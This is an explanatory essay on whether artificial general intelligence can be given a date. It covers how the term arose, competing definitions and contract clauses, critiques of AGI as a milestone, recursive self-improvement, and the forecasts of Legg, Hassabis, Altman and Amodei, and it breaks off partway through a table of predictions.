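# Is AGI a milestone that forecasters can date?

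## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people. Researchers, company heads and forecasting websites have published dates for its arrival, but they disagree about which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. Whether those dates refer to one event, or to any event, depends first on what each forecaster means by AGI.

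The median of a forecast, whether one person's or a group's combined, is the date with equal probability before and after it. Someone with a median of 2035 gives even odds that AGI arrives before then, but may still think 2028 or 2060 quite possible. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that settle a forecasting question. "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" has none, while "Will an AI system score above 90% on this benchmark by 2035?" has at least the beginnings of them, so people who otherwise disagree could agree on the answer. To operationalise a concept is to replace a vague word with conditions that someone can check.

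### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper deals mostly with molecular manufacturing and arms races, and discusses AGI as a second technology that could upset the military balance. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

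Gubrud also doubted that AI development would stop at human level. A machine that only matched human intelligence would still never tire and would have direct access to databases, and its owners could copy it without first giving it a twenty-year education. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He thought real systems would take unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

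Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which seemed too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel objected to "Real AI" because narrow AI is real too. "Strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, implied that a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned only years later that Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence"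 first.

Musser's Scientific American article of September 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the people who rallied around the new term as an iconoclastic community that had held out through the lean 1990s, when, Goertzel says, anyone who talked of building thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, quotes the book's own definition of AGI as covering systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. The definition does not compare these systems with people. Goertzel also thought generality was a matter of degree, since every real system is better at some problems than others. On that reading, AGI was a direction for research, and it would make little sense to give a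 date for its arrival.

Since then, most definitions of AGI have compared machines with people. Musser's most useful point is that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore holds that AGI arrived with those early models. He also told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either consciousness or what he would call artificial superintelligence.

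Published definitions of AGI support his point. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several in a table. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Another definition in the table requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans". Two forecasters could agree on what every future AI system will be able to do, and when, and still publish dates far apart if each used a different one of these two definitions.

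### A formula without a human mark

Legg also tried to define machine intelligence precisely. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced informal definitions by psychologists and other experts to one idea: an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this idea as an equation.

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
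- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a series of coin tosses to guess. It may involve chance, but a computer must be able to calculate its probabilities, and the rewards it pays out can never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
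- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth.
- Σ_μ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all such environments. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. They point out that IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking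 intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. A different weighting could change which of two agents ranks higher.

The formula does capture what the AGI pioneers cared about. Deep Blue gets a very high reward in the chess environment, but the formula gives chess little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment, so its universal intelligence is very low.

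Forecasters can't use Υ to date AGI, though, because it is a continuous scale with no value at which an agent turns from narrow to general. It also has no human reference point. Legg and Hutter left one out deliberately because an IQ score ranks a person against a group, and they thought a relative score would break down for machines that might differ from one another by orders of magnitude and whose average would shift with every advance in technology. Adding a human reference point later would mean calculating Υ for a person, but nobody can calculate it exactly for any agent, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) conceded that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward" and looked for a workable substitute. Even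 with a perfect substitute, someone would still have to choose which score counts as AGI.

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

The definition that forecasters rely on most is much less mathematical. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's idea of a general replacement for workers, but it leaves out the military part and requires systems to outperform people, not just substitute for them. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, defines AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A good deal of economically valuable work is physical, such as fixing boilers. A system that couldn't do this work might therefore fall short of the charter's definition even if it reasoned better than nearly everyone.

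For several years, a great deal of money depended on the charter's wording. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights only to the technology that came before AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost exactly the charter's words. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) complains that an agreement that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition.

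Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 came with a second trigger, "Sufficient AGI", The Decoder reported in June 2025. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits that investors were entitled to. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put the total at about $100 billion, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison cites. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not have to earn the money. The board only had to find the system capable of earning it, using a method that Microsoft had approved. The common retelling, "AGI means $100 billion in profit", is therefore not quite right. The test set a threshold for hypothetical profits, which depend on prices and competitors as much as on what the system can do.

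The next attempt, in October 2025, required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel's role ended six months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended deal on April 27, 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, through 2032, and OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that AGI no longer had any tie to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

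The two companies had excellent lawyers and strong incentives to define AGI precisely. They tried a description, then a profit figure, then a panel of experts, and ended up with two fixed dates. This does not prove that nobody can give AGI a testable definition, because companies rewrite contracts for many commercial reasons.

### Google DeepMind's grid and what followed it

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by levels of automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the performance levels. "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Below these are "Emerging" and, at level 0,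 no AI at all. Generality is either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the entry for "general", which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

On this grid, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso, and the chatbots of 2024 are Emerging AGI. A strength of the grid is that it keeps Musser's two dimensions apart. But "when will AGI arrive?" then has five possible answers, one for each level in the general column, so a forecast that cites the framework without naming a level is of little use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the generality axis too crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they would replace its two categories, narrow and general, with five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

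The 2026 paper by Burnell and colleagues, Google DeepMind's successor to the grid, is mostly about measurement. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give an AI system a range of unpublished tasks, and an outside party would audit the tasks and results. The testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people that the system beats in each faculty, producing a profile of ten scores.

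A percentile against a human group is the kind of relative scale that Legg rejected in 2007, though it provides the human reference point that Υ lacked. That reference point has changed since 2023, from skilled adults to adults in general, and outdoing the median adult at reasoning is much easier than outdoing the median professional at a professional's job. The paper also does not name a profile that counts as AGI. It describes one system above the median on all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile on all ten, and advises further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from the second. Nobody could complete a full profile when the paper came out, because there were no good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, notes that the company offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five weakest areas.

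Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues similarly write that a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" would mark a historic moment. A system far better than any human at mathematics would still fail this standard if it learned from experience less well than an ordinary person does. Under OpenAI's charter, the same weakness would matter only if it kept the system from doing most jobs.

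Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers not to use the term "AGI". According to 吴, he finds it vague, and according to 虎嗅网, he thinks it sounds too much like science fiction. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead uses "powerful AI" for a system that matches or exceeds top experts in most important fields, can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at well above human speed. He sums this up as a country of geniuses in a data centre. The definition covers deployment as well as ability, and the number of copies depends on how many chips a company can buy, so a hardware shortage could delay powerful AI even after someone had built a capable enough model. The level of ability is also far above anything in the 2002 idea of AGI, so listing a date for powerful AI among "AGI forecasts" without a note could mislead readers.

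虎嗅网 observes that the people who define AGI are largely the people whose systems will be judged by the definition. This is true of every definition since 2018 in the table below, which is a reason to examine the last column closely.

| Who and when | What they measure | Where the threshold lies | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Ability to replace human minds in industry and war | Usable wherever an operation would need a person | Anyone who can see whether such operations still need people |
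| Goertzel and Pennachin's book, early 2000s | Breadth, autonomy and learning | None; generality comes in degrees | Nobody, without a cut-off |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Expected reward across all computable environments | None | Nobody; no one can compute the score exactly |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | Better than humans at "most" of it | Labour economists, once someone fixes the list of work and the meaning of "most" |
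| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 to 2026 | Profits that the AI could generate | About $100 billion in total | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approved |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Performance and generality, separately | Five levels, from Emerging to Superhuman | Independent testers, given an agreed set of tasks |
| Amodei, 2024 | Expertise, autonomy, speed and number of copies | Top-expert level in most important fields, in millions of copies | Partly outsiders; only the developer knows how many copies run |
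| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | No human ability missing | Independent testers, if tests existed for every ability |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | Ten cognitive faculties against a sample of adults | None named; the median and the 99th percentile serve as examples | Independent auditors, once the missing tests exist |

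## Is there a threshold that a date could refer to?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that there is an AGI threshold worth finding. People who argue about where the threshold lies usually assume that there is. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that could search the web and run code as it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen was calling it AGI, and Ethan Mollick of Wharton called it a jagged AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't find this crazy. They imagined a far more competent system with the same design. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, but it could not learn a new skill from experience. It might well satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail at many real-world tasks. They argued that if a company announced it had built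 AGI, nobody would have a reason to act differently.

### Why AGI is unlike the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that building a nuclear weapon made sense as a milestone because everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded and because the consequences were immediate. The bomb helped to end the Second World War quickly and rearranged world politics. With AGI, they expect that no level of ability will stand out as the one that matters, and that reaching any given level will not change the world straight away.

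Their main reason is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention. Companies have to turn a model into products, train people to use them and reorganise the work, and governments may have to change the law. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners first tried putting electric generators in place of the steam engine, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn that they could send electricity wherever they wanted and so lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. He and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too.

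When discussing catastrophic risk, they distinguish capability, a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on what people connect the system to and let it do. They point out that Amodei's "powerful AI" mixes the two, since it includes both proving theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials, which requires permission. They think people can withhold permission however capable systems become, helped by regulation and by companies' reluctance to deploy systems they can't supervise.

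The distinction may be harder to maintain in practice. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI oracles that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to. An executive who always follows the oracle's advice gives it power even if its permissions stay the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor then ask how anyone would recognise AGI, and find a fatal flaw in each kind of definition:

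- **Impact.** OpenAI's charter is an example. Whether AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work is a fact about the world as much as about the system. An AI can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run experiments on people. Nobody can tell on release day whether a system meets such a definition, and by the time they can, diffusion has already happened.
- **Internals.** Some researchers want to know whether a system really understands cause and effect, or plans as people do. This is hard to observe. Engineers keep building systems that pass proxies such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, without the humanlike insides that the test was supposed to detect.
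- **Behaviour.** In practice this means benchmarks. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but a company can build a system that gets a high one and is of little use for anything else.

The essay claims both that nobody can recognise AGI when a company builds it and that building it has no consequences. Either claim could be true without the other. The first human infection with a new virus can lead to a pandemic even if nobody notices it at the time. The moon landing was unmistakable but changed few people's plans.

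The difficulty of recognizing AGI when it arrives is less serious for forecasters than it looks, because the answer to a forecast can come late as long as it does come. Economists forecast recessions even though the committee that dates American recessions usually announces their start months afterwards. Forecasters could treat an impact definition the same way, once someone had fixed the list of work. They could settle a benchmark question on the day of the test. But Narayanan and Kapoor identify a real trade-off, because the thresholds that matter become visible late, and testers may find that the ones they can check at once are unimportant.

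### Does nothing follow from building it?

The claim that a declaration of AGI has no consequences was literally false in May 2025, because one contract still made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on such a declaration. But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want to refute the belief that AGI would shock the economy, and the record of AI so far mostly supports them.

Usage lagged far behind ability in 2025. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, relays Sam Altman's admission that under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and under 7% of its paying users used OpenAI's reasoning models on a given day. Those figures are old, and habits may have changed since. Narayanan's 2026 evidence comes from his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The difference matters to employers.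 A firm can hand tasks over to an agent with 70% accuracy if it gets the same 70% right every time, but can safely hand over very little if the agent fails unpredictably three times in ten at any task.

Narayanan also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the result. Coding was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI made coding instantaneous but didn't speed up the rest, an engineer would finish a project only 1.5 times as fast. He gives translation as another example, where machines came close to human quality nearly a decade ago but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

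All of this evidence comes from AI that does part of a job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can move to another, but only until the machine is better at that one too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In November 2025, they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk. The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

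Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that to happen, because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think no company could finish it in a laboratory, since it would have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace of development. They have therefore built much of the slowness into their definition. The claim that nothing follows from AGI is plausible if AGI means a test score in a laboratory, but they don't believe it about strong AGI themselves.

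### Recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in the May 2025 essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could bring sudden changes even if most of the economy adapts slowly, so they want early warning of it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, since a system might count as AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself and not count as AGI. A footnote in the Asterisk essay quotes them as saying that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

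AI research is a large exception to the slow diffusion of technology. Much of the delay usually comes from waiting for people outside the company that invented a technology to adopt it, but an AI company can be its own first customer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, though it has not reached full self-improvement and does not consider it inevitable. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges.

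Code is only one ingredient of research, however. If coding is a third of the work, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole job about 1.4 times as fast. Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, collects several:

- The evaluator METR found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast at coding. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study.
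- The researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the gain in AI research labour at 1.7 times.
- A survey inside Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times.

Even the highest of these would not establish a runaway loop, which requires each generation of models to improve the next by more than the previous one did. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert predicts that friction will prevent this and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential. The AI Futures Project expects, within two to ten years, a loop powerful enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's list of obstacles moot. A better definition of AGI would not settle these disagreements about AI progress.

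Some attention has already moved from AGI to recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the title of a deeplearning.ai article, *RSI Is the New AGI*, suggests. But RSI needs a definition too. Narayanan warns that a company announcing that an AI had built its own successor might only mean that a program had tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, as researchers' programs have done for years. Or the company might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas now improve these systems. Forecasts of those two events could be decades apart.

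### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the "general" in AGI. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he says people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

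The paper's mathematical support is the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning method does better than any other. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. If both continuations count equally, guessing 0 is no better than guessing 1. A learner gains an advantage only when some continuations are more likely than others and its assumptions fit them. Every successful learner, including a person, is therefore a specialist of some kind. This is a weaker objection to AGI than it may seem, because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and the vast majority of those are patternless noise that nobody needs to solve.

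Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability across all environments that Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He calls an architecture general if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and today's large AI models come close. He finds it amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

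Both positions can be true, because "given enough memory" assumes what LeCun says people lack. Neither prevents forecasters from dating AGI, because whether a machine matches people at a given list of tasks doesn't depend on whether the list deserves the word "general". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes LeCun's prediction that machines will one day outdo people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", and a commenter observes that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. LeCun also calls people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". His disagreement with them is about how fast AI will improve, and it would remain if everyone stopped using the term.

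Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new. They reject OpenAI's charter definition because nobody can assess it, but they leave "useful" undefined and name no speed at which a system would qualify, so a forecaster would find their concept no easier to date than AGI.

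### Jaggedness and the ten abilities

Specialisation does cause trouble for forecasters in another way. AI systems are jagged, meaning far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in a 2026 essay that if AI had climbed smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, different definitions of AGI might all have come true at about the same time. With jagged systems, they could come true far apart.

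Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure this unevenness. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they borrowed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human ability tests. It gave them ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of a total score, and 100% counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

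| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

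Stronger models have come out since, so the totals are out of date, but they still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which includes recalling the plot of a film that the user showed it last weekend. Developers work around this by feeding a model long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

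Because the ten abilities come from a theory of human cognition, a company can't choose the ones that suit its product. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with preventing this, but notes that it doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough to qualify. The pass mark is also higher than the wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than having a college degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

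Two systems with the same total score can have very different abilities. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten abilities, while system B scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on memory storage. Both total 90%. System A would be capable but slightly below par at everything. System B could answer almost any isolated question but could never learn a job over several months, because it would remember nothing from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend publishing the score for every ability.

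The two systems also call for different forecasts. System A needs small improvements in everything, which ordinary progress might bring. System B needs a way to store memories, and its other nine scores don't help predict when someone will invent one. The same problem arises with the real scores. A straight line through the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 100% around the start of 2029, but a line through their memory-storage scores stays at zero.

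Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score on ability i, as a percentage of the maximum, and n is the number of abilities. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise imbalance more. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. System A still gets 90%, but system B gets 0 because one of its scores is 0. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which lowers GPT-4's score to 7% and GPT-5's to 24%.

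This captures the effect of a missing ability, but it also involves arbitrary choices. GPT-5's geometric mean should be exactly 0 because one of its ten scores is 0. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces that zero with a tiny positive number. So GPT-5's distance from AGI in 2025 depended heavily on the choice of average, even among people who accepted the same ten scores.

Jaggedness also means that the most consequential systems could arrive before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which conducts all AI research and development without human input, and say that Recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI. For example, an AI might automate its developers' research and still fail the question about last weekend's film.

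### A target that blurs on approach

AGI was still a usable term when people first adopted it. Toner calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Twenty years ago, when AI meant spam filters and programs that read postcodes, all of those ideas were so distant that a vague term was good enough. Today's systems exceed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity “in the foothills of the singularity”* (2026), Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that year that he would probably have called today's systems AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, but that he now notices they still can't learn from experience. Narayanan compares the situation to a voyage to Hawaii, in which one name for all the islands is enough at the start, but the crew needs separate names as the ship gets close.

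The same vagueness therefore matters more to a forecaster as the target gets nearer. Suppose the common definitions of AGI are met one after another over 15 years. Someone in 2005 who guessed 2060, give or take several decades, had little need to choose between them. For someone in 2026 whose median is five years away, the choice could move the date by more than any new evidence about AI. Toner advises naming the change one has in mind, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

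## What did the people who named a date predict, and has AGI arrived?

Shane Legg has stood by one date for longer than almost anyone else in the field. He settled on it around 2009, and at the end of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving it unchanged. He gave human-level AGI a log-normal distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. The mean is later than the peak because a log-normal curve has a long tail on the late side. If the curve starts in 2011, the median is about 2027. In an interview from the same period, Legg gave a wider spread, with a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

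He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, one that had learned nearly all of its basic vision, hearing, movement and language abilities. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022, about three years late. It could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Legg now gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI”*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034.

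Legg's date stayed the same, but the event it refers to may have changed. In 2011 he forecast only one event, and he called "human level" a "rather vague term" because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. If he meant what he now calls minimal AGI, his forecast has held for about 17 years. If he meant full AGI, it has slipped by three to six years, which is a small miss for a forecast that old.

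Legg has also become somewhat more optimistic by keeping his date at 2028. With no AGI by the end of 2025, the 2011 curve would now have a median of about 2030, because the years already past are ruled out. Keeping 2028 therefore implies either that AI has progressed a little faster than he expected or that the target has become easier.

His test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system must first pass everything in a large suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its inner workings then spend months looking for anything it can't do, and it counts as minimal AGI if they find nothing. The test guards well against companies that train for it, but the second stage is much harder to meet than the definition, because most people would also fail something if a hostile team studied them for months.

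### Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

Demis Hassabis has changed his prediction for when AGI will arrive but kept his definition of it, the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) reports that this includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, which makes it close to Legg's full AGI. In January 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away. At Davos a year later he gave it a 50% chance within the decade, estimated five to ten years, and thought one or two breakthroughs were still missing. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, gives his later estimates as three to five years in June and two to three in October.

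In calendar years, Hassabis's forecast went from 2028–2030 to 2031–2036 and back to roughly 2028–2029. Much of his move to earlier dates during 2026 only reversed the delay he had added by that January. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, warns that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Still, a change of definition can't explain these swings. It also can't easily explain why Hassabis now expects something like full AGI at least two years before Legg does, unless Legg has also moved his date since that interview.

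Hassabis has proposed one concrete check, the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Passing would be very impressive, but almost no human could do it, so a system that failed could still match ordinary people.

Sam Altman has mostly replaced AGI with other targets. When someone asked him in October 2025 when AGI would happen, he called the term "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), and said he would rather define and build an automated AI researcher. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports that he set target dates of September 2026 for an "automated AI research intern" and March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher". He added that OpenAI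 might "totally fail".

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and said that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures the amount of work the agents do, but not its quality.

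Altman has since become more critical of the term "AGI". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him calling it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though according to 吴 he stopped just short of calling it the latter. Kahn reports that Altman has also said the world is already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, a claim that is hard to interpret if the term means so little.

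Dario Amodei's forecasts are the boldest and the easiest to prove wrong. According to Kanchwala, he predicted in January 2025 that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything within two or three years. Kahn paraphrases three more predictions he made at Davos in 2026, about software developers, scientific research and white-collar jobs.

| Who | Event as worded or reported | Date given | When said | Who would judge | Status in December 2026 |
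|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | All human cognitive capabilities | 50% within the decade | January 2026 | Nobody named | Hassabis has since moved the date forward |
| Hassabis | The same | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | Nobody named | Open |
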